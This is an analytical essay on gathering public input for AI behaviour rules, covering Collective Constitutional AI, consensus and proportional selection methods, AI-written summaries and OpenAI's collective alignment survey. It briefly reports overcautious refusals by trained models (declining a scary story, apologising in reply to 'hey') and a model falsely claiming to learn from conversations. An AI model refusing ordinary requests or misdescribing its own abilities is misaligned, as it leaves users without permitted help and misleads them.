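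Glenski and Weninger report that Wu and Huberman compared a platform that showed earlier ratings before people voted with one that hid them until afterwards. Hidden ratings followed regular patterns, while visible ratings were either neutral or formed a polarised consensus. The platforms may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Hiding only the early votes is less effective. In the example where 55% prefer rule A, keeping the first 100 votes secret cuts B's chance of winning from about 24% to about 11%. It doesn't help when the two rules are equally popular, because one of them will probably be several votes ahead by chance when the results appear, and later voters will extend its lead.

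Organisers who want to show votes throughout can at least list the options in random order, since ordering by popularity made the music market more unequal. They can also divide participants into several groups that see only their own group's votes, as the music market did with its parallel worlds. If a rule wins in every group, its first few voters probably had little effect on the result. But with 1,000 participants and eight groups, each group would have only 125 people, so some disagreement between groups would be due to chance. A separate group that sees no votes would help organisers judge how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

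## Collective Constitutional AI: from 1,002 Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask Americans how a chatbot should behave. They turned the most widely supported answers into a constitution and trained a language model on it. Huang and colleagues believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They published the anonymised votes, their code and a list of their judgement calls, which makes it unusually easy to see where opinions dropped out of the process.

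### Recruiting people who already followed AI

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not set a quota for race because they depended on the company's demographic tracking. They had considered recruiting through social media advertisements, their own contacts or groups such as Black in AI. Recruiting through such groups would have given more say to people whom biased AI is especially likely to harm, but the organisers decided that a national sample was a reasonable and manageable first step.

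Candidates also had to answer two screening questions, one about which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about which news articles they had read in the past four months. The possible answers included generative AI, TikTok, food and the 2024 elections. Only people who chose generative AI both times could take part.

Huang and colleagues added the filter because people in their pilots had submitted confused and off-topic statements, and attempts to teach participants about the subject had not solved the problem. One statement began "The first time you have a chance at the top" and rambled about a vacation. It looks more like someone tapping a phone's suggested words than an uninformed opinion about AI. A check for careless answers might have removed much of the nonsense without excluding everyone who had not been following the news about chatbots.

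The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, citing a Pew survey from March 2023 in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But about 42% had not, so at that time the filter would have excluded at least two fifths of the target population, and probably many more. PRSA's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023) reports that only 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, while 39% had heard a little. Someone who has heard a little about it has not necessarily both discussed it in the past month and read an article about it. Awareness may have grown before the experiment, but the filter required much more than awareness.

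The possible damage is easy to calculate:

bias = share excluded × (support among people who pass the filter − support among people who fail it)

If people who pass the filter and people it excludes differ by 10 points on some rule, a filter that excludes 42% of adults puts the sample off by 4.2 points. If only people who have heard a lot about ChatGPT can pass, the filter excludes 82% of adults and the error is 8.2 points. Nobody knows the real differences, because nobody asked the excluded people to vote. The differences are probably tiny for a statement such as "AI should be respectful" and larger for statements about how far people should rely on a chatbot.

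The quotas offer only partial protection. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that people with higher incomes and more formal education were particularly likely to know about ChatGPT. The income quota kept rich people from being overrepresented, but there was no quota for education, and within each income band the filter still selected people who followed AI.

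There is a reasonable case for asking only people who know roughly what a chatbot is. A Deliberative Poll solves the same problem by briefing everyone, but that takes much more of their time. Huang and colleagues recommend more extensive education when repeating the process in a community with little experience of generative AI.

### Seed statements, votes and moderation

The website invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and explained that a team of AI researchers wanted its model to behave in line with the public's values. The organisers changed Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also limited writing to fairly patient people, since the median participant in the ordinary Polis conversations that Gelauff studied cast 28 votes in a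 first session.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria set in advance, and 275 remained. Removing three quarters of the statements is severe by Polis standards, but many may have been duplicates, since a thousand people were answering the same question. Other rejections depended on judgement. For example, the organisers removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. They also excluded statements about a product's capabilities, such as a request for the latest information. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

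The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but these figures give 38, perhaps because the total includes votes from people they later removed as invalid. Either way, the average participant judged only about one statement in seven or eight, and Polis's routing determined which ones. A typical statement received at most about 140 votes, far fewer than a sample of 1,002 suggests.

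The organisers started the conversation with 21 seed statements, because people in pilots without seeds had often misunderstood the task. Seven of the seeds came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because the conversation ended with 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

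That is only partly convincing. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word in the finished constitution, where they make up 12% of the principles. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's own document. But the seeds do not seem to have had an unfair advantage in the voting, since slightly under half of them survived, as did slightly under half of statements in general. Participants would probably have written something like "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" themselves if the organisers had not.

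The seeds may have had more influence on what people wrote. The first participants had fewer than 30 statements to vote on, so they had to judge every seed before they could add anything. Their statements then became examples for later participants. The organisers could have measured this influence by randomly assigning participants to separate conversations with different seeds, much as the music experiment used parallel worlds.

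### Group-aware consensus

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the score that Small and colleagues defined. With two groups, it is:

score = probability of agreement in group A × probability of agreement in group B

It is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. The following invented example has one group of 800 people and another of 200.

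| | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | All 1,000 people | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | 95% agree | 60% agree | 88% agree | 0.57 | Dropped |
| Second statement | 86% agree | 86% agree | 86% agree | 0.74 | Kept |

The first statement is more popular overall, but it loses because two fifths of the smaller group do not support it. A group's size does not affect its weight in the formula. If 20 more people in the small group agreed with the first statement, its score would rise from 0.570 to 0.665. If those 20 people were in the large group instead, the score would rise only to 0.585.

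The experiment's cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% agreement in each group, or at least 72.3% in one group if the other was unanimous. A smaller group can therefore block a rule that most of its members do not want, however large the other group is, but it cannot get its own rule into the constitution without overwhelming support from the larger group. A pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does, so people who are unsure help to block it.

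When the groups take opposite sides, a statement and its opposite can both fail. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of the other want a chatbot to put the common good above individual liberty, and everyone else wants the reverse. The first rule scores 0.27 and the reverse rule scores 0.07. Neither enters the constitution, but the model must still answer questions where the two values conflict. Its answers then depend on its other principles and on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

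### A cut-off taken from Anthropic's document

The 0.723 cutoff came from the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not from any pattern in the votes. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution's 58 principles. They then split the public's statements into ideas as well and worked down the ranking until they had 95, stopping at a statement with a score of 0.723. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, the same public statement would have needed more agreement to be included.

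The researchers chose this threshold for practical reasons. Their training method had worked with a constitution of that length and density, and using similar constitutions made the two resulting models easier to compare. They also considered setting a different threshold, or keeping every statement and using the popular ones more often in training. They acknowledge that they had no true reference point for the choice.

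The cut-off was also more precise than the data could support. If a statement's 140 votes came equally from both groups and 85% of each group agreed, its score would be about 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off that chance determined whether they passed.

The recruitment filter could have affected the outcome in the same way. Suppose 87% of people who follow AI support a rule and 77% of other people do, with the same percentages in both opinion groups. Among participants, the rule scores 0.76 and is included. If the filter excluded 42% of adults, support in the whole population would be about 83%, and the rule's score would be 0.69, too low for inclusion. The filter can therefore add or remove a principle by shifting support by an amount that would hardly matter in a yes-or-no vote.

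### What stayed out

Some statements failed because few people supported them, including proposals that AI should have emotion, should be an ordained minister, should not give advice and should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others failed for lack of consensus between the groups. Huang and colleagues give two conflicting examples, one that put the collective good above individual preferences or rights and one that put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. They call both public statements, but both were seed statements that the public only voted on.

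The organisers had tagged eight seed statements, including those two, as potentially controversial. None reappears in recognisable wording in the finished constitution, which does not mention free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustices or support for democracy. The constitution also omits a seed statement against acting as if giving official medical or legal advice, which the organisers had not considered controversial. A company looking for the public's view on how to handle questions about medicine doses would find only general principles about harm, honesty and helpfulness.

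Huang and colleagues also measured how divided people were on each statement. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI development "could potentially transcend partisan divides".

The low figure shows that people with different views can agree on a good deal, but it depends heavily on which statements were available. Almost anyone can support a chatbot that is friendly, truthful and respectful. If participants had written more statements about abortion, guns or immigration, the same people would have looked much more divided. The researchers concede that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to apply it.

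### The public's constitution and the company's

Before training, three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. For instance, they reduced 13 statements about reliability and honesty to eight principles. Merging prevented an idea from gaining extra influence just because many people had written it down, often without seeing that someone else already had. But it also discarded the repetition, which may have indicated what people cared about most. Huang and colleagues say they are not sure they made the right trade-off.

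The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, the form their training method required. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." That change is small, but rewording an absolute rule changes its meaning more. A participant's statement that AI should never provide misinformation became a principle favouring whichever of two answers is less intended to misinform.

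Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles next to the company's 58 and estimates that their concepts overlap by roughly half. The public's version emphasises objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad behaviour. Anthropic's list has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice, non-Western audiences and suitability for children. About a quarter of Anthropic's principles concern threats to humanity or an AI's own desires and power, compared with only a handful of the public's.

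The overlap between the public's principles and Anthropic's was not entirely independent. Anthropic gives two examples of public principles that resemble its own, and one of them, about human rights and protection against discrimination, is a seed that the organisers had based on Anthropic's text. Still, if half of the 75 principles overlap, removing the five seeds taken from Anthropic lowers the overlap only to about 46%.

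Some of the public's principles are so vague that participants were unlikely to reject them. They favour the answer that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient", or that has "the most good qualities". Others conflict with each other. For example, one favours answers that follow the conversation "without filter", while another forbids advice on how to commit unlawful acts. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the process did not require the accepted ones to be consistent. The researchers also did not give important principles more weight in training, so "more convenient" counted as much as "least harmful".

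### What happened in training

Anthropic trained two fairly small models, each about the size of Claude Instant, a cheaper version of Claude at the time. The Public model used the public's constitution, and the Standard model used Anthropic's. Anthropic trained both with the same data, settings and number of steps.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
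| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings are Elo scores, calculated from the choices of people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer. The Standard model's 22-point lead on harmlessness corresponds to winning about 53% of the time, which is a slight advantage. The direction of that advantage is also a little uncertain, because the paper's text calls the score harmlessness and its table calls it harmfulness.

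The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that don't give enough information for an answer to check whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, which include age, race, religion and disability. Huang and colleagues describe the overall difference as clear but small. The gap was especially large for disability, and they suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. The emphasis on objectivity could also have contributed, since a model that more often answers that it cannot tell will rely less on stereotypes.

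The two models did not differ measurably in political balance. Both answered survey questions more like liberals than like conservatives. The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it refused to give political opinions more often, and a refusal doesn't match any group's answer.

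A popular principle can have effects that voters probably did not consider. One public principle favours the "least scary" answer. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. Another principle favours signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter with more data, whereas the Standard model correctly said that conversations did not change it. The public's principles also had effects that many people would welcome. The Public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the Standard model said it had no view. The researchers chose prompts that they expected to draw different answers from the two models, so these examples do not show how often such differences occur.

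### Evidence about the model and evidence about the sample

The constitution was the only planned difference between the models, so the experiment is good evidence that changing a list of principles can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. But Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for both models, and later judged this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

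The public chose the principles, but Anthropic's staff made training decisions without a public vote, and these also affected the result. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. The staff fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness training data.

None of these results shows that the principles represented Americans. If one person had written the same 75 principles alone, the model would have had the same bias scores. The survey comparison doesn't show it either, because people who hold political opinions may still not want a chatbot to express any. A more direct test would be to show both models' answers to a random sample of adults, including people who do not follow AI, and ask which they prefer without revealing which model is which. American crowdworkers rated helpfulness and harmlessness,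 but they had not been selected to match the population.

The organisers' descriptions of the sample vary. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) calls the participants "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Huang and colleagues also call the sample representative, but elsewhere in their paper they say they want to avoid strong claims that it expresses the will of the American public. This caution fits the evidence better. For privacy and ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues did not compare how different demographic groups voted, so their analysis does not show who belonged to the two opinion groups or whether either contained more of the people the quotas had missed.

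### From the experiment to today's Claude

The Public model was a research project, but Anthropic used one of its principles in a product. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which introduced the models announced in March 2024, reports that Anthropic added a principle on disability to Claude's constitution because of the experiment. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic says that it reduced stereotype bias. The idea came from participants, since none of the seed statements mentioned disability and the researchers had made the principle by merging three submitted statements.

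Most of Claude's other principles stayed as they were in May 2023, so Anthropic treated the public's constitution as a source of ideas to choose from. The principle it adopted was uncontroversial and matched an improvement on a standard test. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but it gives the public much less power than the phrase "collectively designed constitution" might suggest.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with the long essay that now guides Claude. In its announcement, the company said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but it mentioned no public vote or survey. Honesty, avoiding harm and respect for people's autonomy appear in both the essay and the public's constitution, but this is weak evidence that one influenced the other, since Anthropic would probably have included such values anyway.

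Askell and colleagues favour judgement over strict rules partly because training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can teach it the wrong lesson. For instance, a model trained to always recommend professional help with emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. They therefore try to explain the rules they do give Claude. A Polis vote records whether people agree with a rule but not why, so someone at the company would have to supply the reasons for it.

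Anthropic has since sought outside views through discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, as described in its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). It hopes these discussions might inform the constitution's content, and it plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions too. Such people may give better reasons than a quick online vote can, but they are specialists and community figures, so their agreement would not show what the wider public thinks. One discussion among scholars, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, has already led Anthropic to test a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. With the tool, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

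## Choosing and summarising statements: what happens to minority views

A public consultation usually produces far more statements than anyone can use, so organisers cut them down to a short list or a summary. The obvious way is to keep the statements with the most approvals. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) that this can shut out almost half of the participants. If 51% agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, the list will contain only statements from the first set.

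Group-aware consensus would leave out both sides' statements, since each side rejects the other's. Polis also reports statements that distinguish each opinion group from the rest. Halpern and colleagues say that this has worked well in practice but doesn't guarantee a representative list. Polis forms at most five groups, so a small minority may not get its own.

### What a proportional list looks like

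Halpern and colleagues treat the choice as an election in which the statements are the candidates and people can approve as many as they like. If 100 people share a list of five statements, any 20 who agree with one another have a fair claim to a place on it. The list satisfies *justified representation* if every group of at least 20 people who all approve the same statement includes someone who approves a statement on the list. With *n* participants and *k* places, the threshold is *n* ÷ *k*.

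The list of most approved statements fails this test in the 51–49 example, because 49 people agree with one another but approve nothing on the list. Including one statement from their set would be enough to pass. A stricter version, extended justified representation, requires more representation for larger groups. If 40 of the 100 people agree on the same two statements, at least one of them must approve two statements on the list.

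A rule called proportional approval voting satisfies both versions. Each participant contributes 1 point for the first statement on the list that they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. The list with the most points wins.

| Statements from the larger and smaller sides | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 0 | 116.5 | 0 | 116.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 106.3 | 49.0 | 155.3 |
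| 3 and 2 | 93.5 | 73.5 | 167.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 76.5 | 89.8 | 166.3 |

A proportional list describes a divided public well, but it can be awkward as a set of rules. For questions about medicine doses, it might give a chatbot one rule to refuse them all and another to answer them all. A consensus rule avoids the contradiction but leaves the company to settle the dispute. Proportional lists are probably more useful earlier, for identifying which disputes to ask the public to settle.

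### Choosing fairly when most votes are missing

To build a proportional list, organisers need to know which statements the same people approve. Taiwan's consultation on Uber had 197 statements, but the average participant voted on only 10.57 of them.

Approval rates alone cannot show whether a list of statements represents everyone. Suppose half the participants approve only statement 1 and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. All three have 50% approval. A list of two must include statement 1 to represent everyone, but organisers can learn this only from people who vote on at least two of the three. Without those votes, they have to guess, and a random choice of two will leave out statement 1 one time in three. If each of the nearly 2,000 participants in Taiwan had cast the average number of votes on randomly chosen statements, about five of them (one in 380) would have voted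 on both statements in any given pair.

Halpern and colleagues proved that if organisers decide in advance which statements each person will see, guaranteeing even basic justified representation can require a very large number of participants. For some list lengths, that number grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the required turnout by about 2,000.

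Software can do much better if it uses earlier votes to choose what to show next:

1. Start with any list of *k* statements.
2. Show each new participant the whole list and a few other statements.
3. Estimate how many points each of the other statements would add under proportional approval voting.
4. Swap the best of them for the least useful statement on the list, and repeat until no addition would help enough.

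With this method, the required turnout grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, and the final list very probably satisfies the stricter version of justified representation. But the guarantee has to hold even for the worst-case pattern of opinions. For 197 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and a 95% chance of success, the formula puts the upper limit on required turnout at about four billion participants.

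Real opinions are much easier to handle. Halpern and colleagues simulated the process on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, assuming each voter cast 20 votes. In 83% of cases, a refined version of their method passed a test that guarantees the stricter standard. Picking the most approved statements passed in only 62%, even with access to every vote. The researchers had to predict missing votes to run these simulations. They also removed statements that over 60% of people approved, because such statements make fair representation too easy.

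Ignoring proportionality can leave many voters poorly represented. In a combined set of votes from Reddit's main politics community and its conservative one, about a quarter of voters approved at most one of the ten most popular items, compared with under 10% for a proportional list.

The proofs assume that participants arrive at random from the population, so they offer no protection against self-selection. In the medicine-dose example, an evenly split country produced twice as many participants in favour as against, so a perfectly proportional list of six statements would have four from supporters and two from opponents.

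### Comparing the selection rules

Justified representation can give a minority more than its share of the chosen statements. Suppose two people approve only statements A and B, and a third approves only C and D. The list A, C, D satisfies justified representation, although it gives two thirds of the places to one third of the people. A *balanced* version prevents this by assigning each chosen statement an equal share of the participants.

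*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares this and other rules on six questions about protests. Between 105 and 307 Americans answered each question on Remesh, and the platform's software predicted the missing votes. The researchers also designed their own rule, which favours varied statements as well as balanced representation.

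| Rule | Strongest result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most approvals | None | Represented people no better than a random choice, and covered the range of opinion worst |
| Bridging: highest approval in the least favourable political group | Consensus across political groups | Needs data on participants' politics |
| Diversity: widest range of opinion | Coverage and least repetition | No guarantee of proportionality |
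| Balanced representation plus variety | Fewest people left with nothing they approved, on lists of two or three | Did not always lead on longer lists |

These results come from the only two controversial questions. On the other four, fewer than 5% of people approved of none of the selected statements, even when five were chosen at random. The choice of rule therefore matters little for statements such as "AI should be respectful".

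Hafid and colleagues found similar results in 174 British groups of five, where every vote was available, except that picking the most approved statement worked best when only one statement was chosen. This follows from their measure, since the most approved statement leaves the fewest people without one they like, though they call the result unexpected. Their own rule's success is encouraging, but they tested it only on past data and used a shortcut that approximates balanced representation.

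These measures count approvals, which may not reflect whether people feel represented. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested this in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. The trial compared Polis's summary with two alternatives. One used social choice theory, the study of voting rules, and was designed to represent every perspective. The other was designed to avoid contradictions between statements within a perspective. People consistently felt the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. Venkat notes that the social-choice method still needs theoretical work before it fully suits real consultations.

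### Minority opinions in AI summaries

A list of selected statements at least keeps people's own words. If a language model instead condenses thousands of comments into a page of new text, an opinion can disappear without anyone having voted against it.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated AI summaries on several qualities, including how well the summaries represented those opinions. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

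To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They used two definitions of a minority opinion. Under the first, the person who gave the opinion thought it differed from that of most Americans. Under the second, software flagged the opinion as unusual. The table shows how much lower these opinions scored for representation than the others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

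| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who felt they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions flagged as unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. The gaps are also not trivial, because the 18 models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

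It is less clear that the summaries were unfair. The two definitions of a minority picked out largely different people. Someone who was unsure about tariffs felt in the minority, although many others had said much the same, while someone who gave a highly unusual answer, about using AI to help ferment kombucha, did not. A short summary of 1,000 opinions should probably leave out the kombucha answer. Neither definition isolates a sizeable group with a shared position, such as the 20% of participants who oppose a rule, which is the kind of group that justified representation protects.

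The judge model's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though much better than those of general-purpose models. The judge may give vague opinions low scores however good the summary is, and people who felt outnumbered often expressed uncertainty. The study is therefore a good reason to check AI summaries for missing views, but weak evidence about how much of a real minority's position gets lost.

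*When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of 1,260 public comments on an American food-benefits rule, argues that standard accuracy scores can make an AI analysis look valid without showing whether it faithfully represents what people submitted.

### The Habermas Machine

Participants can also check a summary themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that lets them do so. Their Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind, uses language models to write a joint statement for a group of about five people:

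1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best drafts.
3. The participants rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants rank those too.

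In a comparison without the criticism stage, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were offered a bonus for winning, so the result does not show that the system beats professional mediators.

The criticism stage moved the statements towards minority views. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question. With the majority's position set at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, which matched the minorities' average share of their groups (29%). After the criticisms, the average rose to 0.36. In a separate experiment, participants preferred revisions that took their criticisms into account to those that ignored them.

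However, a statement at 0.36 is still closer to the majority. Outside readers found no significant difference between the AI and human statements in whether they included the minority's view. People's own opinions also shifted more towards the majority. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

These findings are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues. A dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the text and can object to the draft, whereas the people who wrote the 1,000 opinions on tariffs could not correct the summaries. The comparison suggests that organisers should show people a draft before treating it as their view, but nobody has tested whether the Habermas Machine's results hold for groups of 1,000.

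*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, acknowledges several ways the system could treat people unequally. The system has no special mechanism to ensure that the drafts cover a range of views. The model that predicts rankings may also misread people who write in non-standard English. Organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, but this would not fix poor predictions or a narrow set of drafts. The system also relies on people being sincere, so someone might gain influence by exaggerating.

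In larger groups, optimising for approval might produce short, bland statements, and people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contained invented ones. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. This would make each step easier to inspect, but it could hide a scattered minority. If 100 of them share a view and are spread evenly, each table has one. The group would be large enough for a place on a proportional list of ten, yet every table could reduce its view to a passing clause or drop it.

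Seeking common ground is itself open to objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not argue for steering discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This is a reasonable defence if the statement spells out the disagreement, but a company that reads only the agreed part would still miss the minority's position.

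Using AI to run the discussion may also change who joins it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. In a consultation about how AI should behave, those sceptics may be the minority that the organisers most need to hear from.

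## OpenAI's collective alignment survey and the CoVal dataset

Online consultations miss other groups besides people who are sceptical of AI. Teams in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme struggled to recruit across the digital divide, and some found that their online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI. Opinions in many of the projects also shifted from day to day, so a single survey might have produced different results a week later.

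By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input into its Model Spec. That August, it published the results of its collective alignment survey. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries. A third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, Britain, India, Kenya and Japan.

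Participants had to read English, although they could explain their answers in their native language. A Mexican or Japanese adult who reads English well enough to compare chatbot answers is probably more educated than most people in their country. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias.

### From rankings to proposed rules

Participants each reviewed between five and 20 prompts from an imaginary user, with four possible answers to each prompt. They ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated some criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had to work out what the rankings implied for the Spec, which participants had not read.

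OpenAI used the Model Spec Ranker, a language model that read the Spec, to rank the same four answers by how well they followed it. Where its ranking differed from people's, the researchers looked for a change to the Spec that would bring the two into agreement. For example, people might prefer an answer that gives a medicine dose with a warning, while the ranker ranked a refusal higher. If the Spec already allowed such answers but was badly worded, the researchers would propose clarifying it. If the Spec required the refusal, they would propose a change of principle.

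OpenAI tried two ways of writing proposals. In one, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But as the number of participants grows, a researcher can no longer read every response.

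On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a person and the ranker put about five of the six possible pairs in the same order, compared with three for random rankings.

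The ranker's 78% agreement with people is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, and the company concedes that this probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The ranker's choices may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document. If the agreement were still 78%, little of it could be attributed to the Spec.

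### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI considered only preferences that participants broadly shared, and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not measure. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with a high authority level.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text kept that condition, required the content to be for an unspecified or broad audience, and made clear that the rule applies to any politician, party or campaign. This is a useful clarification,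 but it only slightly changed what is allowed.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have moved it further:

- *Tailored political content.* Many participants wanted the model to produce more of it. OpenAI refused because of the risk that someone would use it to target voters individually on a large scale.
- *Erotica for consenting adults.* A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI said this matched its own earlier intentions. It deferred the change because doing it responsibly needed more research and product work.

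The refusal on political content is easy to defend. A participant who likes one tailored message has not approved a campaign that sends a million of them, and the people who would receive the messages were not consulted. But OpenAI could have expected this problem when it designed the survey. If it had explained the risk of mass targeting and then asked whether the model should write such messages, the answer would have been harder to set aside.

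OpenAI changed its decision on erotica twice, and survey participants' support for allowing it seems to have had little to do with either change. In October 2025 the company said it would allow erotic content for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how its chief executive defended the plan against critics. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) reports that the announcement came as people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the plan to concentrate on business products. It had also run into technical problems in testing, including trouble removing references to bestiality and incest, so its original reason for waiting turned out to be sound.

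### How the prompts framed the result

OpenAI built the prompts around 12 principles in the February 2025 Spec that people could reasonably see as subjective, including expressing uncertainty, being empathetic, refusing erotica and gore, and refusing to help with targeted political manipulation. Participants could disagree with OpenAI only on subjects it had chosen. None of the 12 principles was about advertising, for example, or about how hard a chatbot should try to keep people talking.

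The mix of prompts also affects the overall agreement rate. If people agree with the ranker 85% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on political and sexual content, overall agreement is 80% when four fifths of the prompts are about honesty and 72.5% when half are. The breakdown by topic is therefore more informative than the average.

The format made it hard for participants to weigh one consideration against another. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Someone might approve of an erotic story for an adult but oppose a general rule allowing such stories, because the model will sometimes mistake a child for an adult. A survey that collects only the first judgement will overstate support for the rule. It can also understate support, since a participant who dislikes a particular answer might still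 think adults should be free to ask for it.

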